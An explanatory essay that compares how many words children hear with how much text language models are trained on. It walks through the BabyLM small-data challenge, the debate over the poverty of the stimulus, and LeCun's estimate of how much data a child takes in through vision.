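# Comparing language models and humans on equal data: vision, embodiment and evolution in the count

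## How many words children hear and language models read

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns to predict how a passage of text continues. Developers train these models on thousands of times as many words as a person hears and reads while growing up, or a million times as many, depending on the estimate. Many researchers take this as evidence that people learn much more efficiently than machines. Others object that the comparison is unfair because a word count ignores that a child also sees, touches things, talks back and starts life with a brain shaped by evolution.

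A model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The splits depend on frequency, so the pieces can look odd to a linguist. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "uninteresting", which is split into "un", "int", "ere" and "sting". In ordinary English prose, a token averages about three quarters of a word. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model guesses each next token in its text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) to make the right token a little more probable. Sample efficiency is how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of ability. The data gap is the difference between the number of words used to train a model and the number a person encounters by a given age.

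### What a child hears

Counting every word a child hears is hard, so researchers record some hours and extrapolate. From such samples, the Stanford psychologist Michael C. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, put a soft upper bound at about a million words a month and a lower bound, for children who grow up with little speech around them, at about 100,000. At those rates, a child hears roughly 6 million to 60 million words by the age of five.

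To estimate how many words reading adds later on, Frank assumed two or three books a week, at 100,000 words a book, for ten to fifteen years. That adds around 10 million words a year and brings a literate twenty-year-old to perhaps 400 million, though he allows more for someone who reads constantly. A twenty-year-old at the lower bound who doesn't read books has encountered about 30 million.

Those are bounds, and for most purposes an average is more useful. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, pooled hand-made transcripts of 42 children and got an average of 1,537 words of adult speech an hour. He assumed twelve waking hours a day, which gives 561,000 words a month. A child one standard deviation above the average hears about 1.7 times as much, and a child one below hears correspondingly less. In four sets of recordings, Frank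 found no appreciable change with age between 8 and 36 months, so it is reasonable to multiply the monthly figure by a toddler's age in months, though doing the same for a schoolchild is more of a guess.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as hearing a word. Scaff, Casillas and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of children's verbal input in a forager-farmer population*, made day-long recordings of children in lowland Bolivia and counted the speech in them in different ways. Their strict count included only speech that was near and clear. When they added overlapping talk, background voices and vocal sounds that were not words, their estimate of the children's total input quadrupled. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, cites published estimates of infants' exposure that range from one hour of speech a year to 3,300, or about nine hours a day. Much of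 that range comes from differences in definition rather than from real differences between children, so any single figure for what a child hears depends on the definition used.

### One ratio, worked through

Model developers could in principle give exact counts, but many companies keep theirs secret, and published counts for the same model can differ. Frank (2023) gives 500 billion tokens for GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that made large language models famous, while *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (Kodner, Payne and Heinz, 2023) gives 300 billion. OpenAI assembled about 500 billion tokens but stopped training after the model had processed 300 billion. Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind model, was trained on about a trillion tokens, and another company's model was trained on 3.6 trillion, according to a 2023 leak.

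Training sets have grown much larger since then. In his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the leading models are trained on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He gives no source, so the example here uses 30 trillion, a round figure towards the lower end of that range.

At 561,000 words a month, an average child hears 33.7 million words by age five. A language model trained on 30 trillion tokens reads 22.5 trillion words, at three quarters of a word per token. That is about 670,000 times as many words as the child hears.

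Now keep the method and change the parties. GPT-3 is in the table with its full 500 billion tokens, or 375 billion words.

| Person | Words met | Ratio for GPT-3 | Ratio for a model with 30 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech | 6 million | 63,000 | 3.8 million |
| Average five-year-old | 34 million | 11,000 | 670,000 |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot of speech | 60 million | 6,300 | 380,000 |
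| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot | 400 million | 940 | 56,000 |

The largest ratio is 4,000 times the smallest. Choosing the quiet household over the bookish adult accounts for a factor of 67, and choosing the newer model over GPT-3 accounts for a factor of 60. Neither factor measures how well people or models learn. When Patel writes of a difference "close to a million fold", he assumes an adult with 200 million tokens. That ratio requires a training set of 200 trillion tokens; with 10 trillion, the ratio for the same adult is 50,000.

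Converting tokens to words is a smaller source of error. In Frank's 2026 study, 24 million words of transcribed talk with children came to about 47 million tokens, or nearly two per word. The usual rule of three-quarters of a word per token would predict 32 million. An error of that size changes a ratio by about half, which is small compared with a factor of 67.

A more serious problem with the model's side of the fraction is that the size of a training set measures how much text the developers used, while sample efficiency depends on how much the learner needed. A model may learn subject-verb agreement early in training and use the remaining trillions of tokens to learn things like chemistry and case law. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues point to experiments in which models captured most syntactic and semantic information after 10 to 100 million words but needed far more to acquire knowledge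 of the world. If that is right, the gap for grammar alone may be small or even nil, while the gap for everything a chatbot can do remains enormous. (The tests behind such results have critics, discussed below.) The age of the person in the comparison should therefore depend on the ability being compared. A five-year-old is a suitable comparison for grammar, but not for passing law exams. For the skills of an educated adult, the relevant figure is the one in the bottom row of the table, which is still very large at 56,000.

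### Where the 92,000 years come from

Newspapers and talks often express the gap in years. The source is a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, *Brains over Bots* (2025), which states that a human learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. The British research centre LuCiD repeated the figure in *New Research Shows Why Toddlers Still Beat AI at Learning Language*. Neither release includes the calculation, but at Frank's average of 6.7 million words a year, 92,000 years of listening would come to about 620 billion words, or some 830 billion tokens, which is between the sizes of GPT-3's and Chinchilla's training sets. Hearing 30 trillion tokens at the same rate would take more than three million years.

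The figure also depends on the imaginary learner always hearing speech at a small child's pace and never reading. Someone who read day and night at 250 words a minute would get through the same 620 billion words in about 4,700 years. The figure also depends on the doubtful assumption, described above, that ChatGPT needed all of its text to learn language.

The releases announced a theoretical paper, *Constructing language* by Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026), which argues that children build up their language from the input they receive. According to the institute's summary, children's advantage lies in how they learn rather than in how much information they get. But the summary also describes coordinated signals from all the senses and objects that infants explore with their hands and mouths, and these signals are information too. A child gets less information than ChatGPT only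 if one counts words alone, a practice that critics of the ratio object to.

### The charge of unfairness

Their argument can be set out in three lines.

1. A learner's efficiency is the ability it gains per unit of all the input it receives.
2. Words are only part of a child's input, while they are nearly all of a language model's.
3. So the ratio of words misstates the relative efficiency of children and models.

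The argument is sound, but it leaves the size of the error unknown. That depends on whether the uncounted input helps with the ability being tested. Seeing a dog while somebody says "dog" plainly helps a child learn what the word means, but it is much less obvious that years of watching dogs help anyone form a relative clause. If part of a child's experience contributes nothing to grammar, adding it to the child's total makes the numbers look more equal but explains nothing about how grammar is learned.

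Efficiency can also be defined as ability per word, which makes sense for a developer who is short of text but has plenty of video. On that definition the ratio is accurate, and what the child sees is part of the explanation for it. Frank treats the disputed inputs this way. His three candidate explanations for human efficiency are what evolution built into the brain, the richness of sensory experience, and the social, interactive character of the language children get. His critics list the same three things as inputs that the comparison leaves out. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what to count. The remaining question is factual, and it is how much each of these inputs reduces the number of words a learner needs.

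Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, following the linguists Tal Linzen and Marco Baroni, call a direct comparison of models and children "unfair to both parties", since the models have vastly more text and the children have senses and caregivers who direct their attention. Frank adds that the way abilities are measured is just as uneven. Researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard reasoning problems, then compare the results as though both had taken the same test.

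People have tried to make the comparison fairer in three ways. The first is to train a model on only as many words as a child hears. This removes the data gap, but the model still cannot see or converse, so a failure is hard to interpret. The second is to add the missing inputs to the human side, such as the light that reaches the eye or the long history of natural selection, but nobody knows how many words a second of vision is worth. The third is to compare the model with many people instead of a single child, on the grounds that very many people wrote the text it learns from. A ratio of 56,000 can then be read as the lifetime language of 56,000 well-read young adults.

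### What the comparison is for

Which repair is right depends on what one wants to find out, and people in this debate want to find out different things.

For an engineer asking whether better learning algorithms remain to be found, a strictly fair comparison matters less than it seems. Humans reach adult competence on a few hundred million words at most, so learning from that few words is possible, whatever else went into it. The engineer still needs to know what makes humans so efficient. If it is the way the brain updates itself, somebody may be able to copy the method. If it is years of vision, or structure that evolution took ages to find, a new algorithm would need a substitute, so these belong in the count. Frank gave a practical reason to care about data efficiency: developers of ever larger models risk running out of good text.

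A developmental psychologist may ask whether a language model is a model of a child, meaning that it learns in a similar way. The two would then have to match in everything that could affect learning, not just the number of words. Few researchers think that current systems meet this standard. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026), a study of small models similar to OpenAI's GPT-2, rejects the idea that GPT-2 learns as children do and defends the comparison only as possibly informative. Kodner and colleagues look at the mistakes that children and models make. Children often give irregular verbs a regular ending ("feeled" for "felt"); in studies of German, English and Spanish, such forms make up 5 to 10 per cent of what they produce. They hardly ever give regular verbs an irregular form, such as "wang" for the past tense of "wing". According to Kodner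 and colleagues, neural networks have failed to reproduce this asymmetry in forty years of work, even though their overall accuracy has improved enormously. Such a difference counts against the models as models of children, however many words they are trained on.

The oldest question, from linguistics, is whether a learner can get the grammar of a language from the input at all. Noam Chomsky's argument from the poverty of the stimulus holds that the sentences children hear are too thin a basis for what they come to know, so some of the knowledge must be innate. His standard illustration is the English question. A child learns to turn "The dog is hungry" into "Is the dog hungry?" The rule could be to move the first "is" to the front, or to move the "is" of the main clause. The two rules give different results only in longer sentences, such as "The dog that is barking is hungry." The main-clause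 rule gives "Is the dog that is barking hungry?", while the other gives the ungrammatical "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" Children settle on the main-clause rule, and Chomsky claims that they hear too few questions of this longer kind to have learned it from them. Millière notes that how few they hear is disputed.

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi argued that language models refute Chomsky's approach to language, because they master grammar with a "relatively unconstrained" design that has no grammar built in. Kodner and colleagues replied that he had left out the number of words. By their estimate, children get at most about ten million tokens a year, and by the age of three they largely follow the grammatical rules of their community while knowing fewer than a thousand words. Chomsky's question was always how anyone learns grammar from so little language, and a model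 trained on 300 billion tokens does not address it.

Piantadosi had already answered that methods for training on small datasets will "inevitably improve". Kodner and colleagues doubt that this is inevitable, because for four decades the field has succeeded by adding data. Their deeper objection comes from mathematical work on learning, which has established that the wider the range of patterns a learner can consider, the more data and computation it needs to find the right one. A network that learned grammar from as few words as a child hears would have to favour some generalisations over others from the start. Linguists call such a preference a prior, or an inductive bias, and Kodner and colleagues ask how it would differ from the innate grammar that Piantadosi rejects. They add that existing networks already have such biases. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained several kinds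 of network on a small set of examples that fitted both a rule about word order and a rule about the hierarchy of phrases. Some designs favoured the hierarchical rule, and others the word-order rule.

The point about trade-offs is right, but it proves less than its proponents want. Piantadosi can accept that every learner has biases and still deny that children's biases are specific to language. If a general-purpose network learned to form English questions from 30 million words, it would have biases, but they would look nothing like a universal grammar. The existing giant models are evidence against only the strongest innateness claim, that no amount of exposure alone could be enough. Millière reaches roughly the same conclusion, that the models plausibly undermine claims that grammar is unlearnable in principle, but that challenging the argument about real children requires models that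 learn from a realistic amount of data.

An experiment that uses a language model to test what children can learn has to remove the model's advantages, but it can leave the handicaps. The model should therefore get no more words than a child hears. It can still lack sight and hearing, because if it learns a rule without them, Millière argues, a child who has them should be able to learn it too. A failure is much weaker evidence, since the child may succeed thanks to something the model lacked. Kodner and colleagues think failures are more informative than successes, because a model can pass a test without having the knowledge the test is meant to detect.

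Kodner and colleagues give an example from BLiMP, a widely used collection of minimal pair tests. A minimal pair consists of a correct sentence and a nearly identical incorrect one, and a model passes if it assigns the correct one a higher probability. Some of the pairs are meant to check whether a model can match a verb to a subject some distance away. They found that in two thirds of these sentences the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, but the subject is always the first noun in the sentence. A model that matched the verb to the leftmost noun would get every item right. This does not show that any model works this way, but it means that a good score on these items is poor evidence that a model grasps sentence structure. The small-data results that Piantadosi relied on used the same collection.

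Researchers also disagree about how much data is realistic. Several, including the organisers of the BabyLM challenge, a competition in training models on child-sized data, settled on 100 million words, roughly what a ten-year-old has heard. Kodner and colleagues object that children learning English produce most of the constructions in the tests by age three or four, after hearing a third as many words. At Frank's average rate, children would have heard 20 to 27 million words by that age, which is closer to a quarter of the 100 million.

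## Training models on as many words as a child hears: the BabyLM challenge

The simplest way to correct for the difference in data is to give a model no more words than a child gets. Alex Warstadt and Samuel Bowman made the case for such experiments in 2022. As in Millière's argument, a success is much stronger evidence than a failure, provided that the model had no advantage over a child. That also rules out labeling the nouns and verbs for the model or building grammar into it. A failure does not necessarily show that a learner needs innate grammar or the senses the model lacks, since the model may just be a poor learner.

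Since 2023, Warstadt and colleagues have run a yearly competition, the BabyLM challenge, to try to produce such networks. Entrants train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words (the Strict track) or 10 million (Strict-Small), and all models are evaluated on the same tests. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) bases the larger limit on an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve, which was rounded up to 100 million. The smaller limit is tight, since at Frank's average rate a child hears 10 million words in eighteen months.

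### What the models read

In 2023, entrants in both tracks had to use text supplied by the organisers. The organisers later changed the mixture and let entrants bring their own text, within the same word limits. The two versions of the 100-million-word collection compare as follows, in millions of words.

| Source | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribed talk with young children | 4 | 29 |
| Children's books | 9 | 26 |
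| Film and television subtitles | 31 | 20 |
| Adult conversation | 9 | 9 |
| Wikipedia in simple English | 15 | 15 |
| Ordinary Wikipedia | 10 | none |
| Other books | 9 | none |
| Subtitles of educational videos | 10 | none |

The newer mixture is closer to what a child hears, though over 40 per cent of it is still writing, and the transcripts in the first row include the children's own speech. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) released a cleaned version for that year's challenge, because an analysis had found more hateful and toxic sentences in this supposedly child-friendly collection than in the training text of some larger models.

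Winning teams have often moved away from it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports what the winning models were trained on. The 2024 winner used equal parts of the BabyLM text, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a set of textbook-like passages written by a larger language model. Only about a fifth of that mixture was transcribed speech, and a tenth was speech to children. One of the 2025 winners used no speech to children at all.

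### What the rules leave unequal

Training normally runs through the whole text several times, and each pass is called an epoch. The first two rounds of the challenge limited the number of words in the text but not the number of epochs. The organisers argued that people also revisit their experience in memory, and cited evidence that brains replay it. Bazin and colleagues object that this is a large assumption about how children learn grammar and that the organisers did not justify it. A child hears a sentence once, and what she replays later is presumably not a perfect transcript.

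Since 2025, models have been limited to ten passes over their training data, for a total of a billion words in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small. At Frank's average rate, hearing a billion words would take about 150 years. Choshen and colleagues set the limit because they consider hundreds of repetitions developmentally implausible, and because teams that could run more passes had an advantage.

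The organizers have not limited computing power itself. They note that, by some estimates, a child's brain has more computation available than any BabyLM entry uses, so it is unclear whether the models have an advantage. They also thought that making entrants calculate their computing power would discourage people from entering.

A less obvious inequality is that entrants may have a larger language model write or rewrite training text, or comment on their own model's attempts. The words given to the small model count towards its limit, but the larger model's training text does not, unless the entrant copies the larger model's probabilities directly. *Qwenfant* (2026) describes an entry for a new track in English, Dutch and Chinese that ranked first when its developers submitted it. They used a language model to summarise and translate the training text. Their average score was 50.2, compared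 with the organisers' 38.9, and they attributed roughly nine points of the gain to preparing the text. A summary by a model trained on a large part of the internet contains more information than a parent's sentence of the same length, so for Warstadt and Bowman's purposes it gives the small model an advantage over the child.

### The tests

The main test of grammar is BLiMP, the collection of minimal pairs whose agreement items Kodner and colleagues criticised. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, and random guessing gets half of them right. Twenty paid volunteers each judged 335 pairs. They agreed with the answer key a little under 90 per cent of the time individually, and their majority verdicts matched it 96 per cent of the time. In 2023 the organisers removed test items with words that appeared fewer than twice in the 10-million-word collection, so that a model would not fail for lack of vocabulary.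 They also added a supplement about questions and dialogue. One of its items tests whether a model predicts "you" in the reply to a question that begins "Can I".

GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE test comprehension, for instance whether one sentence follows from another or whether two questions mean the same. Large models can pick up a task through in-context learning, which means using instructions or a few examples in the prompt, with no change to their weights. When the organisers tried this with small models, the results were often no better than chance. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the internal mechanisms for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than the current rules allow. Entrants therefore train their model further on examples of each task before testing it. A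 GLUE score measures how well the first training prepared the model for this further training, and doesn't show that the model already understood the sentences.

The Mixed Signals Generalization Set, or MSGS, is the test that bears most directly on Chomsky's argument. It trains a model on examples that fit two rules and then checks which rule the model learned. In one exercise, every training sentence in the target group contains both "the" and an adjective ("The big dog barked"), and the other sentences contain neither ("A dog barked"). The tester then presents "A big dog barked". A model that includes this sentence in the group has relied on the adjective, which is a grammatical category, while a model that leaves it out has relied on the word "the". Scores run from −100, for a model that always follows the superficial rule, to 100, for one that always follows the grammatical rule.

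### Small models against a giant

The first round drew 162 models. ELC-BERT, by Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel, won both text tracks. Each layer of the network can use the output of all the layers before it. The organisers also ran the same tests on Llama 2, a Meta model with 70 billion weights. It was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, which is about 15,000 times as many words as the Strict track allows.

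| Model | Training text | BLiMP | GLUE | MSGS | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 2 trillion tokens | 84 | 84 | 26 | 71 |
| ELC-BERT | 100 million words | 85 | 78 | 47 | 74 |
| ELC-BERT | 10 million words | 80 | 74 | 29 | 66 |
| Best model supplied by the organisers | 100 million words | 75 | 70 | 13 | 60 |

Warstadt and colleagues reported that the winning design, ELC-BERT, had outperformed models trained on trillions of words. That is true of the weighted total, but only because of MSGS, which makes up a fifth of it. ELC-BERT's 21-point lead over Llama 2 on MSGS added four points to its total, and its overall margin was three. Without MSGS, Llama 2 would come first. Llama 2 also did better on GLUE, even though it worked from prompts while ELC-BERT had extra training on every task.

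On the BLiMP pairs, 15,000 times as much text gave Llama 2 no advantage, which supports the suggestion that a model needs most of its text for things other than grammar. ELC-BERT scored ten points more than the organisers' own best model with the same 100 million words, so some of the data gap for grammar evidently reflects designs that nobody had tuned for small amounts of text.

The same two researchers won in 2024 with GPT-BERT, which combines two training methods that developers normally keep apart. GPT-type models predict the next word from the words before it. BERT-type models fill in hidden words in a sentence using the words on both sides. A GPT model produces its prediction for the sixth word at the fifth position, while a BERT model produces it at the sixth, where the gap is. Charpentier and Samuel moved the prediction for each gap one position to the left. Both methods then train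 the network to predict the word after the current position, so one set of weights can be trained on both.

According to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024), GPT-BERT scored 86.1 on BLiMP when trained on 100 million words and 81.2 when trained on 10 million. For 2025, the organisers retrained it under the ten-pass limit, in versions that mixed its two training exercises in different proportions. The best version averaged 63.0 on the tests of language ability, compared with 55.4 for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 design. The proportions made little difference, but letting the model see both sides of a gap during the test usually added several points.

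A child hears the middle of a sentence before the end, though she may go over the sentence again once it is finished. Among the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the best one that only predicts the next word scored 75 on BLiMP after training on 100 million words. So part of the small models' success depends on using later words to predict earlier ones, which no listener could do in real time.

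### The state of the contest in 2025 and 2026

The 2025 round was smaller, with 32 models, and no entry in the Strict track beat GPT-BERT. The prize for language ability in that track went to a diffusion model, which learns to restore passages with varying numbers of words missing. It scored 58.4, well below GPT-BERT's 63.0. The Strict-Small prize went to a model trained mostly on the words that were hardest for it to predict. It scored 58.3, one point above GPT-BERT in that track and almost level with the Strict winner, which was trained on ten times as many words. Charpentier and colleagues found that some entries were comparable to a 70-billion-weight Llama model on BLiMP, but that all of them trailed both that model and people on GLUE.

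In the 2024 round, scores rose with computing power, which suggested that models might succeed on small data just by using more computation per word. In 2025, with the cap on passes, neither text track showed a strong link between computing power and scores. Most of the earlier advantage may have come from extra passes, but that is only a guess because the two tracks had just 22 models between them.

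The organisers rank the 2026 models by an average of nine measures, so the totals can't be compared with those from earlier years. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the public Strict-Small ranking as of 8 September. The team's own entry led with 42.25. An AI system called Qiushi Engine did the research for that entry, from reading the literature to designing and running the experiments. GPT-2 scored 37.38. Eight leading entries from other teams scored between 40.67 and 41.80, so the order at the top is weak evidence of which method is better.

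The separate measures are more informative. Yang and colleagues' entry and its closest rivals scored between 67 and 73 on BLiMP, well below the 81.2 that GPT-BERT scored in 2024, before the limit on passes. In the Strict track, *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a study of a French model, reports 80.75 as the best English score on the public leaderboard by early May. Teams that aim for the best average may give up some accuracy on grammar, and the limit on passes may also lower scores by a few points. Whatever the reason, two years of competition have brought no visible improvement on BLiMP, the test that made the small models famous.

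The models remain weak on other tests. In one, they are given a description of people moving objects between boxes and have to identify what a given box contains. The leading Strict-Small entries got 17 to 29 per cent right; in the version that the organisers introduced in 2025, which has five possible answers, guessing would give 20. Their scores for everyday physical knowledge, 36 to 41, are close to the 37.5 expected from guessing. Even with 100 million words, the best result that *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) lists for elementary knowledge of the world is 59.54, on a test where guessing gets half the answers right. One would expect a child's other experience to matter for these abilities, and a large gap remains in them when models and children are matched on words.

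### Why easy-to-hard ordering disappoints

Parents speak more simply to a two-year-old than to a ten-year-old, and BabyLM entrants have most often tried to imitate this. They sort the training text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary or grammatical complexity, and train the model on the easiest text first. Machine learning researchers call this curriculum learning. In 2023 one team tried many such orderings and found few improvements over random order, and most other attempts did no better. The 2024 results were similar.

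In 2025 the successful schemes used the model's state to determine the order of the training text. One method estimated how much each example affected the model's predictions, and another identified text that the model was still uncertain about. Both helped, but the gain came from grouping similar examples rather than from starting with easy ones. However, some models with fewer than 200 million weights did benefit from training on simplified text before the originals. Simple speech may still help children, because a toddler who cannot follow a long sentence may get nothing from it, whereas a network adjusts its weights after every sentence, including the ones it predicts badly.

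### Harder grammar

BLiMP covers constructions that appear in almost any large body of English. Small models do much worse on the constructions that children rarely hear, which are the basis of the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. Bazin and colleagues collected results on these constructions. GPT-2, trained on 10 million words, scored 65 per cent on minimal pairs that another team built around the classic examples in the innateness debate. On forming English questions, as in the barking dog example, it scored barely above chance, whatever text it was trained on and even with 50 million words. Earlier networks trained on about 10 million words of talk with children also failed to learn the main-clause rule.

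Another experiment used questions in which one question phrase fills two gaps, such as "Which letter did you burn without reading?" Here, "which letter" is the object of both "burn" and "reading". Adults accept such sentences easily but can't have heard many of them. Networks trained on 10 million words of conversation with children barely beat chance on these questions or on ones like "What did Ann buy and Ben sell?"

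Bazin and colleagues conclude that the BabyLM results don't refute the argument from the poverty of the stimulus. They are responding to Piantadosi and to a 2025 paper by Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who they say claim such a refutation. They also say, as Warstadt and Bowman do, that the models' failures don't prove that grammar is innate.

In the studies that Bazin and colleagues reviewed, the networks that failed on the rare constructions were GPT-2 and other standard designs. GPT-BERT and the later winners appear only with their BLiMP scores, and these designs, which learn best from little text, have yet to be tested on the rare constructions, the hardest material. A better design added ten points on BLiMP, so it would be worth knowing whether one also helps with these constructions.

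### Slow learners, or learners of something else?

For some grammar, the models seem to be learning slowly and to need only more text. In research that Warstadt and colleagues cite, models of the BERT family came to favour grammatical rules over superficial ones on MSGS, but only after training on more than a billion words, which a child would take well over a century to hear.

Other results fit the idea less well. Bazin and colleagues found that models learn most of what they will learn about BLiMP from the first 10 million words. Training on 100 million words helps little with the constructions they were doing badly on. On the English question, results were as poor at 50 million words as at 10 million, and on some other questions more text made the results worse. If the models were only slow, we would expect their scores to rise at least gradually.

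Scores that stay flat early in training can still rise later, though. Throughout training, Charpentier and colleagues gave models a test that required choosing a past tense for an invented verb like "veed". Scores did not improve for the first 10 to 50 million words, then began to climb. Somebody who had stopped at 50 million would have concluded that these networks could not learn the pattern. The experiments on English questions stopped at about that point, so they can't rule out a late improvement. They do show that these designs, trained on about as many words as a child hears, have not learned what most children know by the time they start school.

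### Do the tests have anything to do with children?

Critics also doubt that choosing between two sentences is a fair test of grammar. A person can tell that a single sentence is wrong without seeing a correct version, so the models face an easier task. Defenders reply that the probability a model gives a sentence depends mostly on the sentence's meaning, so comparing two sentences with nearly the same meaning should isolate the effect of grammar. This is a decent reason for using pairs, but it doesn't stop models from using shortcuts such as relying on the leftmost noun.

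The organisers have responded to the wider complaint by adding tests of how closely a model resembles people. Some check whether readers slow down at the words to which a model gives low probability, or whether the model learns words in the same order as children. Scores on these tests don't track scores on grammar in any simple way. In 2025 the Strict-Small winner for resemblance to people scored 31.5 on that measure, while the winner for language ability scored 8.4 on it. On the 2026 Strict track, the order in which GPT-2 learned words had a slight negative correlation with children's. Another study in the 2025 round found that children produced "a" before "the", whereas the models learned "the" first.

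The type of text the models learn from has surprisingly little effect. In one comparison, GPT-2 scored the same on BLiMP after 4.3 million words of talk with children as it did after the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that children and models learn in different ways, since a model of a child ought to be sensitive to what makes a child's input special. They may be right, but BLiMP may be too coarse a test to detect the difference, and GPT-2 did better with child-oriented text than with Wikipedia on the harder set of pairs. The organisers argue for small models without claiming that they fully resemble children. They say that each difference removed between a model and a child makes an experiment on the model a better guide to the child, and that equalising the number of words removes the largest difference.

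## Counting what a child sees: LeCun's calculation and the case of blind learners

The BabyLM challenge makes the comparison more equal by giving the model fewer words. Another approach is to keep the model's trillions of words and count everything the child sees as data too. The best-known attempt at this is by Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist when he made the calculation and has since moved to AMI Labs, a company that builds AI from video and other sensor data rather than from text alone.

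### The original sum

LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, started from a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours (57.6 million seconds), or about eleven hours a day. He counted two million fibres in the child's two optic nerves and assumed that each carries about 10 bytes a second. He compared this with a language model trained on 10 trillion tokens, stored at two bytes each because two bytes can distinguish 65,536 different tokens.

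- Child: 2 million fibres × 10 bytes × 57.6 million seconds = 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 1,150 terabytes
- Model: 10 trillion tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes, or 20 terabytes

The child has taken in 58 times as much data as the model, which LeCun rounded to 50. On these figures, a baby overtakes the model after less than 300 waking hours. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text, but LeCun's point was that this text contains far less data than a child sees in four years. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he concluded that most of what people know comes from observing and interacting with the world, not from language.

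LeCun has since revised his figures. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) gives each fibre 1 byte a second instead of 10. The model now has 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each, as it already did in the slides of LeCun (2025). The child's total falls to 115 terabytes and the model's rises to 90, so the child's lead, previously 58 to 1, is now 1.3 to 1. LeCun still concludes on the slide that the child "has seen more data than an LLM", but with 40 trillion tokens, which some developers have already used, the model would be slightly ahead. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in which he put both amounts at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, which is a tie rather than the lead for the child that the headline claims.

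### How much an optic nerve fibre carries

Most of that change comes from the rate per fibre. The usual source for this rate is *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, in which Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig ganglion cells, the retinal cells whose long extensions form the optic nerve. They showed the retina short films that imitated natural motion, such as objects moving past or the jumps of the animal's own gaze, and repeated each film 60 to 100 times.

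A ganglion cell sends signals as brief electrical pulses. Koch and colleagues calculated how much a cell's pattern of pulses varied over the course of a film and subtracted how much it varied between showings of the same film. Variation between showings is noise, so the remainder measures how much information the pulses carry about the picture. This was 6 to 13 bits a second, depending on the type of cell.

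They then multiplied each rate by the number of cells of that type. For example, about 6,000 cells of the fastest type send 13 bits a second each, or 78,000 altogether. The total for the 100,000 fibres of the guinea pig's optic nerve was 875,000 bits a second, just under 9 bits per fibre. A human retina has about ten times as many ganglion cells, and from this Live Science got the often-repeated figure of roughly 10 million bits a second for a human eye.

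Nine bits is about one byte, so LeCun's new figure agrees with the experiment and his old one was about nine times too high. He does not explain the old figure, but he may have written bytes when he meant bits, or he may have been thinking of the nerve's maximum rate. Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that particularly strong stimuli can drive these cells to 50 pulses a second. At two bits a pulse, that is 100 bits a second per fibre, close to LeCun's old figure of 80, though nobody's eyes sustain that rate all day.

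The lower figure is also uncertain, and could easily be several times too high or too low. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, but neighbouring cells respond to overlapping patches of the scene and carry some of the same information, so the true total is probably lower. They also had no separate measurements for the cell types that make up the last 30 per cent of the fibres, so they gave them an average rate. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites two other experiments with different results. One on guinea pigs found averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of cells, and one on rabbits, using flashes of light, found 2 to 3.

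### The sum corrected, line by line

Extending LeCun's 2024 calculation to a twelve-year-old triples the child's total, making it about 170 times the language model's. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the changes from earlier rows.

| Change | Seen by age twelve (terabytes) | Text (terabytes) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's 2024 figures, tripled | 3,500 | 20 | 170 |
| Older children sleep less: 200 million waking seconds | 4,000 | 20 | 200 |
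| 10 bits a second per fibre, not 10 bytes | 500 | 20 | 25 |
| The second eye adds only a fifth | 300 | 20 | 15 |
| 40 trillion tokens, not 10 trillion | 300 | 80 | 4 |
| Text measured by its information, not its storage | 300 | 20 | 15 |

The correction for the second eye is a guess, but some correction is needed because both eyes see nearly the same scene, which LeCun counted twice. The larger training set is realistic for 2026. Alibaba trained its Qwen 3 models on 36 trillion tokens, and Meta trained Llama 4 Scout on about 40 trillion, though Meta's figure includes images as well as text.

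The last row needs explanation. Two bytes is the space a token takes up on a disk, whereas Koch and colleagues measured how much the pulses narrow down what the eye is looking at. The corresponding measure for text is how much a reader who knows the preceding letters learns from the next one. In English that is only about one bit per letter, because the next letter is usually easy to guess. A four-letter token therefore carries about 4 bits, a quarter of the 16 it takes up on disk.

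Even this row overstates the child's data relative to the text. The figure of one bit per letter excludes nearly all the repetition in English, while the retinal figure still includes whatever neighbouring cells repeat and everything that stays the same from one second to the next. I would therefore put little weight on the difference between 4 and 15.

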